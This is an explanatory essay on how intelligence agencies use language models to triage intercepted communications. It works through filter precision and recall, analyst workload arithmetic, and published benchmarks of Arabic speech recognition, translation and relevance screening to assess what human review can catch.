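# Human review of intelligence filtered by language models when there is too much to read

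## How intercepts are filtered and what human review is for

Signals intelligence is intelligence from electronic signals, such as phone calls, emails, messages, and the emissions of radars and weapons systems. The best-known agencies that collect it are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). An intercept is a communication that such an agency collects without the participants' knowledge. Agencies have long collected many more intercepts than their staff can read or listen to. They therefore practise triage, sorting intercepts by likely importance so that people review only some of them.

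For decades, agencies sorted intercepts mostly by phone number, email address and keyword. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now transcribe a call, translate it, score its relevance and summarise it before any analyst sees it. Officials who discuss these tools usually add that a person still checks the output and makes the decisions. How much that person can catch depends on what was done to the intercept before it reached them.

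### One phone call, from the cable to a decision

Suppose a man in Lyon calls a number in Aden and talks for four minutes in Yemeni Arabic. Near the end he says, "Don't send your cousin on Thursday." The call would take roughly the same route as a real intercept.

The first part of that route is fairly well documented, though the documents are old. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the group of British parliamentarians that oversees the spy agencies, took classified evidence on GCHQ's filters and published a heavily redacted account. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a report by the US National Research Council, models the NSA's process as five steps: extract, filter, store, analyse, disseminate. No agency has published where in the process it uses language models, so the middle part below (transcription, translation, ranking, summary) is a reconstruction from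 tasks that officials have mentioned.

The agency first has to choose which channels to tap. Internet traffic, which now includes many ordinary phone calls, runs over about 100,000 "bearers", the separate channels inside fibre-optic cables. The committee found that GCHQ could reach a small percentage of these and at any one time tapped only a fraction of the ones it could reach, picking them for the likely value of their traffic. If the Lyon call travels over a bearer that GCHQ isn't tapping, nobody at the agency will be able to look at it or know that it took place.

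If the call does cross a tapped bearer, software checks it against a list. The National Research Council calls an entry on such a list a "discriminant", and one of its examples, all telephone calls from France to Yemen, fits this case. GCHQ had two main methods. The simpler one collected whatever matched a known target's identifier and automatically discarded the rest. The other, used on fewer bearers, applied rules that discarded most of the traffic, then ran searches combining several criteria and put the results in an index. Analysts could write new searches of this kind, but they could not browse freely or open anything outside the index.

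Rejection at this point is final. In the American model, the system holds unselected data for minutes or hours, for technical reasons, and then deletes it. The discard pile is made up of the items that a filter rejects and that no person normally sees. If the man in Lyon had used a neighbour's phone to call a number that nobody was watching, a filter that looked only for known numbers would have discarded the call, whatever he said.

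If the call gets through, software turns the speech into text, which is not new. The Intercept (2015) reported that documents from the Snowden archive showed the NSA making wide use of speech recognition, which made calls searchable "not perfectly, but well enough" to greatly extend the reach of eavesdropping. In The Intercept's *The Computers Are Listening*, Thomas Drake, a former NSA linguist turned whistleblower, described the pressure after September 2001 by saying "There weren't enough ears." A transcript drops tone, hesitation and sarcasm, and it can get words wrong. If the line crackles and the software misses "don't", the transcript will show a man in Lyon asking for the cousin to be sent on Thursday. An analyst with doubts can play the recording if the analyst understands Yemeni Arabic and the storage period (GCHQ has one, of undisclosed length) has not run out.

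Translation comes next. The Arabic word translated as "cousin" might mean a cousin, a friend or a comrade, but the translation has to use one English word. The system shows the Arabic beside the English, but an analyst who reads only English can't use it. In practice, a linguist can read the original if someone thinks to ask for one.

Analysts may still never examine a call that passes the filter. GCHQ lacked the staff to examine every item, even among those it knew related to specific targets, and no analyst ever looked at the vast majority of what the simpler method collected. The committee called the percentage "striking" but redacted it. For the other method, analysts saw a table of results, much like a page from a search engine, and opened whatever looked promising. Ranking doesn't delete anything, so the call in position 4,000 is as available as the call in position 1 until the storage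 period ends and the agency discards both. If no analyst opens the call before then, the effect for the man in Lyon is about the same as if the filter had rejected him at the start.

A summary might reduce his four-minute call to "Caller discusses relative's travel on Thursday." Even when the transcript is correct and the summary contains nothing false, it omits the one thing that mattered. The analyst may be able to open the full text, but has no particular reason to do so for such a dull entry in a long list.

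The analyst's work adds another layer of filtering. According to the National Research Council, a counterterrorism analyst usually starts from a "seed", such as a phone number already linked to a threat, and queries the databases to see who talks to whom. The results go into a working file and then into a report. Reports normally mask the names of Americans until a reader asks for them and gives a valid reason. No rule requires reports to omit the alternative explanations the analyst considered or the biases weighed in each source, but these "do not travel with the document", according to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*. The minister or commander who makes the decision gets a paragraph of prose. The audio may still be on a server, but they are very unlikely to hear it and probably would not understand it.

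### What language models add to keyword search

A keyword search for "sarin" misses a conversation in which two people refer to the chemical by a nickname. Language models can match on meaning. Software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for passages whose numbers are close to those for the analyst's question. An analyst could ask for "calls in which someone cancels a journey" and find the Lyon call, although it contains neither "cancel" nor "journey".

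Machines that read cheaply are a real gain because they could show analysts much that older filters missed. People never read everything, so a language model should be compared with the filter it replaces or supplements. Of the trillions of communications that crossed the internet daily in 2015, GCHQ analysts examined only thousands, according to the committee. The committee was also surprised to learn that the main value of bulk interception to GCHQ came more from the information surrounding communications than from their content. Reading content at scale was too expensive.

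But a match on meaning is harder to check. When a keyword search returns a call, the analyst can see at once whether the word is there. The analyst can't tell from a similarity score of 0.83 why that call matched, or why another call scored lower.

Models can also summarise many documents at once. If an analyst asks what is going on around the Aden number, a model can produce one page from three hundred calls. To verify that page properly, somebody has to go back to the calls, which is the work the page was meant to save. Spot checks of the cited calls will catch a misquotation but won't reveal that the model left out the one call that contradicted the rest.

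The model's output is also prose with conclusions in it, so it resembles finished analysis, whereas an old-style index was plainly a list of things to read. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments "sound authoritative", so analysts may give them too much weight, and that models can produce many hypotheses that are convincing and wrong. GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned a study from CETaS, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), on how to present "AI-enriched intelligence" to people in government. The term covers any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning, so the Lyon summary would count.

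The Cipher Brief article argues more hopefully that AI tools could record every step of an analyst's reasoning, so that readers receive a searchable log instead of a compressed report. That would restore much of what reports now lose, if readers with little time open the log. By contrast, *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also from the CIA's journal, sketches a future in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. Nobody has described such a system in operation, but it is hard to see when a reviewer would step in.

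### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of important items that the filter passes on. Precision is the share of passed items that are important. For example, a filter might pass 100 of 10,000 collected calls to analysts. If 20 of the 10,000 calls are important and the filter passes 15 of them, its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 100, or 15%. The other 9,900 calls, including five important ones, go to the discard pile.

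Analysts learn their filter's precision in the course of their work, because they read the 85 useless calls. They don't learn its recall, because they would have to search the 9,900 to find the five missing calls, and they never do that in normal work. A filter can therefore seem to its users to be improving while it misses more of what they need. Precision and recall also apply to human reviewers, who find only some of what matters and pass on some material that is useless.

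### What agencies have disclosed by the end of 2026

The strongest public evidence comes from New Zealand. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026) reported on the country's domestic security service and its signals intelligence agency as their independent inspector-general, with access to classified material. He confirmed that AI was in use for "triaging large, complex or unstructured data for further human analysis", and he was reassured that neither agency had relied on AI outputs for decisions. That reassurance does not cover errors in triage, which determines what people get to analyse. If an intercept is wrongly rejected, no person gets to make a decision about it. Horsley does not say in his unclassified summary which tools the agencies use or whether the data include intercepts. He reported only an "impression" that both agencies understood the need for staff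 to verify AI outputs.

The CIA has said more about its plans for AI than about its current practice. In an April 2026 speech, covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The projects included translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The other uses he described were still planned. AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, check drafts against the agency's standards and triage material for analysts, and within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents.

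It is unclear how much people were involved in that first report. Semafor titled its 2026 article *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, while Defense One reported only that AI generated it. Neither outlet gave the report's subject or said whether anyone checked the text before it went out. The CIA also works mainly with human sources, so its practice may not reflect how intercepts are handled.

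The best recent statement about the NSA describes a plan and does not confirm that language models now rank the agency's intercepts. In September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that the agency was "looking at how to use an AI" to triage far more than it does now, and that volume "has always been a problem", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. The agency's direction is still fairly clear. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that it would regroup around five mission centres from October, and *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) put full operation at January 2027. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the deputy director wanted access to "all"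 AI models, but that wish arose from a government programme for testing models and is weak evidence about triage.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone imagery for the US government, has publicly gone furthest in automating intelligence products. Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that it was circulating products marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) that no human hands had touched. As Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* explains, the label distinguishes machine analysis of the image from machine distribution of the product, so that readers can ask further questions. Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check products used for targeting and warning. Although these products concern imagery, they show that one US agency already sends out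 some intelligence without prior human review and relies on the reader to be careful.

Outsiders mostly have to infer how British intelligence agencies use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies "appear to be using AI in many ways" and that the tools can "likely" map relationships and identify targets. This caution is warranted because the group relied on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches. It quotes one direct admission from 2024, when the then heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said they were using AI for tasks from summarisation to picking out key information in large amounts of data. Journalists have also reported that Israeli military intelligence built its own language model using intercepted Arabic conversations. The legal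 implications are already disputed. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that such models erode the rules protecting Americans.

None of these disclosures includes figures on how review works in practice, such as the minutes spent on each item or how often analysts open the original or overrule a summary.

### Four conditions for review to be meaningful

Decision-makers delegate their "senses and sense-making" to intelligence services, according to *AI and Expertise*, an article written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin. A minister can't sit in on another government's meetings, so a service listens and interprets on the minister's behalf. When the service uses a language model, it delegates some of that listening and interpreting to software. Human review is the check on this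 second delegation, and it means that somebody can answer for the result.

For human review to work as a check, the reviewer needs time, access to the source material, and authority to reject the machine's output, and must form a judgement independently of the machine's.

Access to the Lyon call means having the recording and someone who understands it. An analyst who compares the summary with the English translation checks only the summary, not the transcript or the translation. If the transcript left out the word "don't", the translation and the summary will match, and the comparison won't reveal the error.

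Authority means that an analyst who distrusts a summary can keep it out of the report without first proving it wrong. The analyst should also be able to open an item that the system ranked low. GCHQ analysts could do this only for items in the agency's index.

Independence is harder to arrange, because the analyst usually sees the machine's version first. Psychologists use the term automation bias for relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. This can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong machine advice. For example, the summary wrongly lists the cousin as travelling on Thursday, the analyst trusts it instead of playing the recording, and border police spend the day waiting for him. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the call is in the index without a flag, the analyst opens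 only flagged calls, and nobody learns that the journey is off. The analyst could have opened that call, but could not have opened one in the discard pile, however alert they were. One way to protect independence is to have the analyst listen to the recording before reading the machine's summary.

That takes time, and so do the other conditions. The Lyon call lasts four minutes, and reviewing it takes longer if the analyst replays the unclear parts or fetches a linguist. Its summary takes a few seconds to read. An agency that adopted summaries to get through more calls will find it hard to give analysts the time to listen.

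## The arithmetic of too many messages and too few readers

Suppose an agency collects 1,000,000 intercepts a day, and 100 of them matter. Its filter passes 95 of those 100 to analysts, along with 1% of everything else. These numbers are invented because no real agency publishes such figures, but the formulas that connect them apply to any filter whose output people review.

Even a filter that wrongly passes only 1% of the 999,900 useless intercepts lets through 9,999 of them each day. Together with the 95 useful intercepts it passes, that gives analysts 10,094 items a day, of which only about one in 106 matters.

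### Why a good filter passes mostly useless items

The base rate, the share of all intercepts that matter before any filtering, is one in 10,000 here. If b is the base rate, r the filter's recall and f its false alarm rate (the share of useless items it wrongly passes), then:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

For the invented agency this gives 0.000095 ÷ (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%, so about one passed item in 106 matters. When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising recall to 100% would therefore improve the share only to one in 101, while halving the false alarm rate would improve it to one in 54. For half the passed items to matter, the filter could wrongly pass only about one useless intercept in 10,500.

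Axelsson worked through the same problem for software that detects break-ins to computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The example was a small network with 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions a day. For two-thirds of alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise false alarms on no more than one in 100,000 harmless records. If it raised them on one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected operators to stop paying attention long before the share fell that low.

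With each false alarm, a stranger also reviews somebody's private call without any benefit. *Dataveillance and the False-Positive Paradox*, by Parra-Arnau and Castelluccia, starts from the same statistical effect to measure the total cost of a surveillance programme.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a filter is. The invented filter makes the right decision on 99% of intercepts, but a filter that threw everything away would be right on 99.99%. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a RAND study for the US defence department, gives a less extreme example, also invented. An analyst receives 10,000 images a day, ten of them useful, and has time to look at 100. Unaided, the analyst finds one useful image every ten days. A system with 99% accuracy but 10% recall raises that to one a day, while a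 system with 98% accuracy and 62% recall raises it to three a day.

### Load, capacity and the queue

The invented agency has twenty analysts, who each work eight hours a day and need two minutes to examine an item properly. Together they can examine 4,800 items a day, which is their review capacity, but they receive 10,094.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this constraint in terms of time. Proper review requires V × L to be no greater than C, where V is the number of items arriving each day, L is the minutes each one needs, and C is the minutes of reviewing time available. Here V × L is 20,188 minutes and C is 9,600, so the load is 2.1 times the capacity.

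When that ratio stays above 1, the backlog grows without limit, here by 5,294 items a day. By Little's law, the wait for a new item is roughly the backlog divided by the number of items finished per day. After a week the backlog is 37,058 items and the wait is nearly eight days. After a month the wait is 33 days. If the man in Lyon calls on a Monday about his cousin's journey on Thursday, an analyst who takes items in order won't reach his call until well after Thursday.

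Reading the newest items first would deal with the delay, but the analysts would never reach the older ones, and the agency would delete them when the storage period ran out.

A ratio just under 1 can still produce long queues, because intercepts arrive unevenly and analysts can't save spare time from quiet days for busy ones. In the simplest textbook queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average number of items waiting or in progress is the ratio divided by one minus the ratio. That is one item at 50% of capacity, nine at 90% and 99 at 99%. A team of twenty copes better than a single server, but its queue also lengthens sharply as the ratio nears 1.

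British agencies had a similar backlog before language models existed. The Intercept (2016) reported on a top-secret 2009 study of PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the calls, texts and internet data of people named on ministerial warrants. In six months it collected more than 5 million communications, and officials had not viewed 97% of them. These people were already suspects, so the base rate was presumably much higher than one in 10,000. In a draft report of February 2010, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that it could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully" and so risked an intelligence failure. The 97% figure doesn't show how many of the unviewed items mattered or prove that a shortage of time explains all of them, though another secret report, from March 2010, attributed material that investigators had not fully assessed to "a lack of staff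 and tools".

Feinstein and Kaplan (2011), in *Counterterror intelligence operations and terror attacks*, model an agency that must divide its resources between collection and analysis while a terrorist organisation adapts to how well the agency performs. They stress the harm done by the queues that form when an agency collects more than it can analyse, and contrast the balance they recommend based on their model with what they call overcollection by US agencies.

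### Reading faster, reading fewer

The obvious remedy is to hire more analysts. At two minutes an item, the hypothetical agency needs 43 instead of 20. A rich government could pay for them, but finding enough people who understand Yemeni Arabic would be harder. Until they arrive, the agency can let the backlog grow, spend less time on each item, or make the filter stricter.

Comparing these options requires knowing what share of important intercepts the filter and the analysts together find under each one. An important intercept is found only if the filter passes it, an analyst opens it, and the analyst recognises what it is.

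combined recall = filter's recall × share of passed items read × share recognised on reading

Suppose the filter passes 95% of the important items, and fairly competent analysts recognise 70% of the important items they read, at two minutes per item. If the analysts could read everything the filter passed, they would find 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5%, of the important items. With time for only 4,800 items chosen at random, they read 47.6% of the pile and find 31.6% of the important items, missing more than two-thirds.

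If the analysts instead give every item equal time, each item gets about 57 seconds. That is better than leaving half the pile unread as long as they still recognise more than a third of the important items at that speed. They may well manage this with short text messages, but for a four-minute phone call they would have to rely on the summary, and then they would no longer be checking it. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity, when promotion left them fewer hours per application. Because patent examiners face applicants who want approval, the finding about reduced searching applies to analysts better than the finding about leniency.

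A stricter filter would pass only the items with the highest scores. How much this reduces recall depends on the filter. Suppose it passes 4,800 items a day, including 85 of the 100 that matter. The analysts can then spend two minutes on each item and will find 59.5% of all the important items. To match that by skimming all 10,094 items at 57 seconds each, they would have to recognise about 63% of the important items among them.

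On these numbers, the stricter filter is the best of the three, and the reason applies generally. Reading a random 4,800 of 10,094 items discards more than half of them by chance, and a filter whose scores are at all informative will choose better than chance. Ish and colleagues find that, under a fairly mild assumption, the best setting flags exactly as many items as the analysts can review, so an agency that gains or loses staff should reset its filter. *Optimizing classification in intelligence processing* (Costica, 2010) adds delay to the calculation. It treats the filter and the slower work after it as two successive queues, so that the agency can weigh missing an item against handling it late.

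But a stricter filter discards fifteen important intercepts a day instead of five. An analyst who learns a new name next week can search for it in a backlog, but not in intercepts that have been discarded.

Real analysts don't choose at random, either. *Information Selection in Intelligence Processing* (Nevo, 2011) simulated a person working through more intercepted conversations than they could finish, in a network modelled on the group behind the bombing of the US embassy in Tanzania. Each conversation the person screened changed the odds that other conversations between the same people, or their contacts, were worth hearing. Simple rules for following up the most promising pairs did nearly as well as elaborate ones. *Finding the needles in the haystack* (Dimitrov, Kress and Nevo, 2016) is a later journal article on the same problem. If the invented analysts chose this well, they would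 find more than 31.6%, but no more than 66.5%. However, the simulated screener never misjudged a conversation, and no new ones arrived during the work. An analyst who follows promising leads also learns little about people who haven't yet looked promising.

### What a reviewer can and cannot put right

People placed after a filter are good at removing its false alarms. Suppose the agency does hire its 43 analysts, and they wrongly report 1% of the useless items they read. They then report about 166 items a day, of which 66 or 67 matter. Precision has risen from under 1% to 40%, so the officials who receive the reports have good reason to be pleased with the arrangement.

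They can't see from the reports what is missing. The filter discarded five important intercepts, and the analysts read 28 or 29 more without recognising them as important. The analysts' misses are the larger loss in this example, and training, more time or a second reader could recover some of them, but not the five that the filter discarded. Combined recall is a product of shares, none of which can be greater than 1, so even perfect analysts with unlimited hours would find only the 95% of important intercepts that the filter passes.

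The discard pile will also look clean to anyone who checks it casually. Only five of its 989,906 intercepts matter, or about one in 198,000. Axelsson noticed that when real events are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however poor the detector. If the filter missed 50 of the 100 important intercepts, more than 99.99% of the discard pile would still be useless. An agency can sample the pile to estimate recall, but if all twenty analysts did nothing else, they would find an important item about once every 41 days.

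### When people and models miss the same items

A reviewer might also serve as a second opinion. Suppose a model rates each passed item, an analyst reads it too, and the agency loses an important item only if both miss it. If each misses 30 out of 100 important items and their errors are independent, the agency loses only 9. If they miss exactly the same items, the second opinion doesn't help and the agency still loses 30.

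Real cases fall in between. With φ as the correlation between the two sets of errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical) and m as the share that each one misses:

share missed by both = m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 questions on topics such as factual accuracy and unsafe behaviour by AI agents to language models and to 416 people recruited online. On the questions set aside for testing, the correlation between errors (φ) was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. With φ at 0.41, the formula predicts that both will miss about 18 items out of 100, twice as many as if their errors were unrelated. At 0.60, they will both miss about 22. A person is therefore a better check on a model than another model is, but much worse than a reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the model's.

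In the same study, the most common answer in groups of three people was right on 62.5% of all the questions but on only 36.7% of those the model got wrong. When the groups saw candidate answers from the model first, they were right on 20.6% of the questions the model got wrong. Their overall score hardly changed, because they did better on the questions it got right. Shi and colleagues treat this as a comparison between conditions, not as proof that seeing the model's answers caused the difference, and their raters were not intelligence analysts.

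In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone who doesn't know how accurate a model is can still be sure of gaining from it. If the model's forecasts have at least some relation to the truth and its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, a cautious weighting of the two always helps. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only when the model is accurate enough, and the person's judgement poor enough, to outweigh the overlap, and by then the person is close to handing the job over to the model. On forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

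People and models can make the same mistakes on intercepts for many reasons. For example, both may dismiss an important call because it sounds dull, or misunderstand one because the transcript is missing a word.

### Would a better filter solve it?

Many people will argue that filters are improving fast, so the agency only has to wait. Suppose it gets a filter that passes 98% of what matters and only 0.1% of the rest. Analysts now receive 1,098 items a day, of which one in 11 matters. They have almost nine minutes for each, enough to play a four-minute call twice. Even if they spend only two minutes on each and are no better at recognising what matters, the filter and the analysts together find 69 of the 100 important intercepts instead of 32, with no extra analysts.

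It also leaves the analysts busy for less than a quarter of the day, which makes it tempting to collect more. If collection grows tenfold, the result depends on whether the new traffic contains anything important. The last column of the table assumes two minutes per item, 70% recognition, and a random choice of items when the analysts can't read everything.

| Filter and daily collection | Items reaching analysts | Share that matters | Load ÷ capacity | Important items found |
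|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter, 1 million, 100 matter | 10,094 | 1 in 106 | 2.10 | 32 |
| Better filter, 1 million, 100 matter | 1,098 | 1 in 11 | 0.23 | 69 |
| Better filter, 10 million, still 100 matter | 10,098 | 1 in 103 | 2.10 | 33 |
| Better filter, 10 million, 1,000 matter | 10,979 | 1 in 11 | 2.29 | 300 |

If the extra nine million intercepts contain nothing of value, the agency is almost exactly where it began, even with a filter ten times better at rejecting rubbish. If important items are as common among them as in the first million, the analysts are just as overloaded but find 300 a day instead of 69. They miss the other 700, but the agency previously had no access to 900 of the 1,000. An agency could reasonably prefer this outcome, which is the best argument for collecting more than people can read.

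The share of useful messages in the new traffic would have to be measured. But GCHQ picked the cables it tapped for their likely value, which suggests that the cables it would tap next carry a smaller share of useful messages. Axelsson similarly expected that faster machines on computer networks would produce more log data, but probably without a proportional increase in intrusions.

Growth doesn't have to come in one jump. If the number of analysts stays the same and their load grows by a share g each year, Naito's formula for the years until overload is:

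years = ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + g)

With the better filter, capacity starts at 4.4 times the load. If the load grows 30% a year, it reaches capacity in about five and a half years. Doubling the number of analysts adds only 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate extends the original period to about ten and a half. Naito has in mind patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people send them, and assumes the growth rates instead of measuring them. An intelligence agency has more control, because it decides which channels to tap and which rules to apply. The invented agency's twenty analysts could spend two minutes on every item the better filter passes from about 4.4 million intercepts a day.

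## Tests of language models as transcribers, translators and filters

Agencies don't publish how well their filters work, but researchers have tested models on public material like that handled at each stage of the job: phone calls, dialect speech, slang, and long lists of documents to sort for relevance. A model that does very well on one kind of material can do badly on another, so an average score is a poor guide to how well it will handle a particular phone call.

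### Transcribing speech

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. A reader can follow nearly everything in a transcript with an error rate of 7%, but is mostly guessing at 50%.

Arabic is a hard test for speech recognisers because people talk on the phone in dialects, which differ from the Modern Standard Arabic of newsreaders and from each other in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recognisers on 120 hours of standard Arabic and eight dialects. Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 had a word error rate of 7.0% in standard Arabic, 20.0% in Syrian and 23.1% in Lebanese. OpenAI's gpt-transcribe had rates of 7.6%, 26.9% and 30.4%. The researchers work for a company that makes one of the twelve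 systems, so their ranking deserves some caution, but all twelve did worse on every dialect than on standard Arabic.

Speech recognisers have still improved a lot. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, had an error rate of 45.4% on the same Lebanese clips, about twice Microsoft's.

Other tests used harder material. *Arab Voices* (2026) compared 14 models on speech that included the dialect of Aden and Taiz, which the man in Lyon would hear on his call. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) used new recordings of native speakers of 17 dialects describing pictures, so no model could have been trained on them. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) ran a competition, *NADI 2026*, that included a test on audio cut to half the sampling rate of an ordinary phone call, to simulate a bad connection. *Ramsa* (2026) covers Emirati speech, including a programme in which people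 talk fast and over each other.

| Speech tested | Lowest word error rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 5.6% | Khaled and colleagues |
| Syrian | 20.0% | Khaled and colleagues |
| Aden and Taiz, Yemen | 28.8% | *Arab Voices* |
| 17 dialects, describing pictures | 35% | Ghahroodi and colleagues |
| Dialects over a simulated bad connection | 43.2% | Sullivan and colleagues |
| Mixed dialects, speaker's country not given | 44.2% | Sullivan and colleagues |
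| Mesopotamian Arabic, Iraq | 71.2% | *Arab Voices* |
| Fast, overlapping Emirati conversation | about 73% | *Ramsa* |

The tests used different models, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Some of the errors are harmless, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and the scoring counts acceptable variants as mistakes. In one part of their competition, Sullivan and colleagues found that merging the variants of a single letter removed about 2% of the measured errors, and they treat that as a minimum.

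The recordings in these tests are short clips, broadcasts and spoken descriptions of pictures, not intercepts. Even ordinary phone speech is scarce. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) notes that no public collection of real Saudi call-centre audio of useful size exists. An agency with years of its own recordings and linguists' transcripts could train a better recogniser than any in the table. But the callers it records may also mumble, switch languages and use worse phones, and outsiders can't tell whether the better training data would make up for the harder audio.

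An agency also has to know which dialect a recording is in, if only to find the right linguist. The standard software in Sullivan and colleagues' competition identified the dialect correctly 81% of the time on the kind of recording it was trained on, and 29% on new kinds. The best competitor reached 56%.

### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes produce fluent text that has nothing to do with the audio, which is harder to notice than a garbled transcript. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a loss of grounding, in which the software keeps producing text after the audio has stopped guiding it.

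In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers asked several models what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview returned a sentence about rising tuition costs in higher education. Gemini-2.5-Flash returned "She asked if I had seen the movie." One model, Step-Audio-2-Mini, correctly reported white noise. These models are a year or more old, and the example doesn't show how often they fail this way.

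*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that a manual check of 1,950 transcripts of English and German parliamentary speech found fluent, fabricated content in 142 of them, or about 7%, even though parliamentary microphones are good. An analyst who reads only the transcript can't spot such content unless it is as out of place as the tuition costs.

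### Translation, slang and private codes

An English-speaking agency mostly needs translation into English, which is the easier direction. *Alexandria* (2026) tested 24 language models on written dialogues in the dialects of 13 Arab countries. The models scored consistently higher when translating from dialect into English than from English into dialect. Google's Gemini models did best, and Mauritanian Arabic was the hardest dialect. But a Gemini model wrote the dialogues in English before people translated them into dialect, so they are tidier than real phone calls between relatives.

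Scores fall when the input is speech. In the competition run by Sullivan and colleagues, the leading system for translating spoken dialect into English scored 14.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. It scored 27.5 on Jordanian speech, 8.5 on Moroccan and 0.4 on Emirati. The Emirati score is so low that it may reflect a fault in the system as much as a hard dialect. An overall score of 14.2 means that the output rarely resembled what a translator wrote, but not that 86% of the meaning was lost, because BLEU also penalises good paraphrases.

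A second model may not reliably catch the first one's mistakes. El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues (2026), in *AlexandriaX 2026*, asked teams to build software that finds and classifies errors in machine translations from English into five dialects. The best entry scored 49.8 out of 100. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a model acting as judge gave GPT-5 at least 4.7 out of 5 for translations from standard Arabic into the dialects of seven countries. GPT-5 may well deserve those marks, but the low score in the first test is a reason to check them.

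Slang is harder because a literal translation can be fluent but wrong, an error that reporters have also described in Israeli wartime intelligence. *Far Out* (2026) tested models on Indian and Australian slang. Their best average accuracy was 80% when they chose the missing slang term from a list, which a real call would not provide, and 13% when they had to supply the term themselves. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) found that every model defined queer slang less well than people did, but that the models improved when the prompt included an example sentence or mentioned that the term was slang. An analyst can add that hint only for words they already suspect are slang.

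Some speakers disguise their meaning. Chinese customers write coded complaints in online reviews, and *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), named after one of them, tested whether models could tell which reviews contained code. Gemini-2.5-Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek-V3.2 best balanced detection against false alarms. Strangers have to understand a restaurant code, so examples of it are all over the internet, but there are none for a code that two people agree on in private, such as "the cousin" for a parcel. A target who suspects that a machine is reading may also write messages to mislead it.

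The evidence on irony and hints is less clear. The strongest commercial models did well on the tests of implied meaning in *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), which are in Slovene, a language with few speakers. The researchers warn that much of the material overlaps with older tests, which the models may have seen in training. The tests were also written, so they leave out tone of voice.

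### Screening for relevance

The closest public equivalent of triage is screening papers for a scientific review. Reviewers search databases, get thousands of titles and abstracts, and decide which papers to read in full. A paper rejected at this stage, like a rejected intercept, usually never gets another look.

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared how people and language models screened 1,131 abstracts about the social meaning of gaze. Full reading later confirmed that 316 of the papers belonged in the review. A single experienced reviewer found 82.9% of the 316, a team of four trained assistants found 82.3%, and GPT-5.4 found 82.6%. All three kept between 42% and 45% of the abstracts for full reading. The model did about as well as the people, but all three missed more than one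 relevant paper in six.

The way the researchers supplied the abstracts seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 got 82.6% when it received them in batches and 66.8% when it received them all at once. The study didn't isolate this factor, but an agency that buys a model because of its published recall should still test the model in the agency's own set-up.

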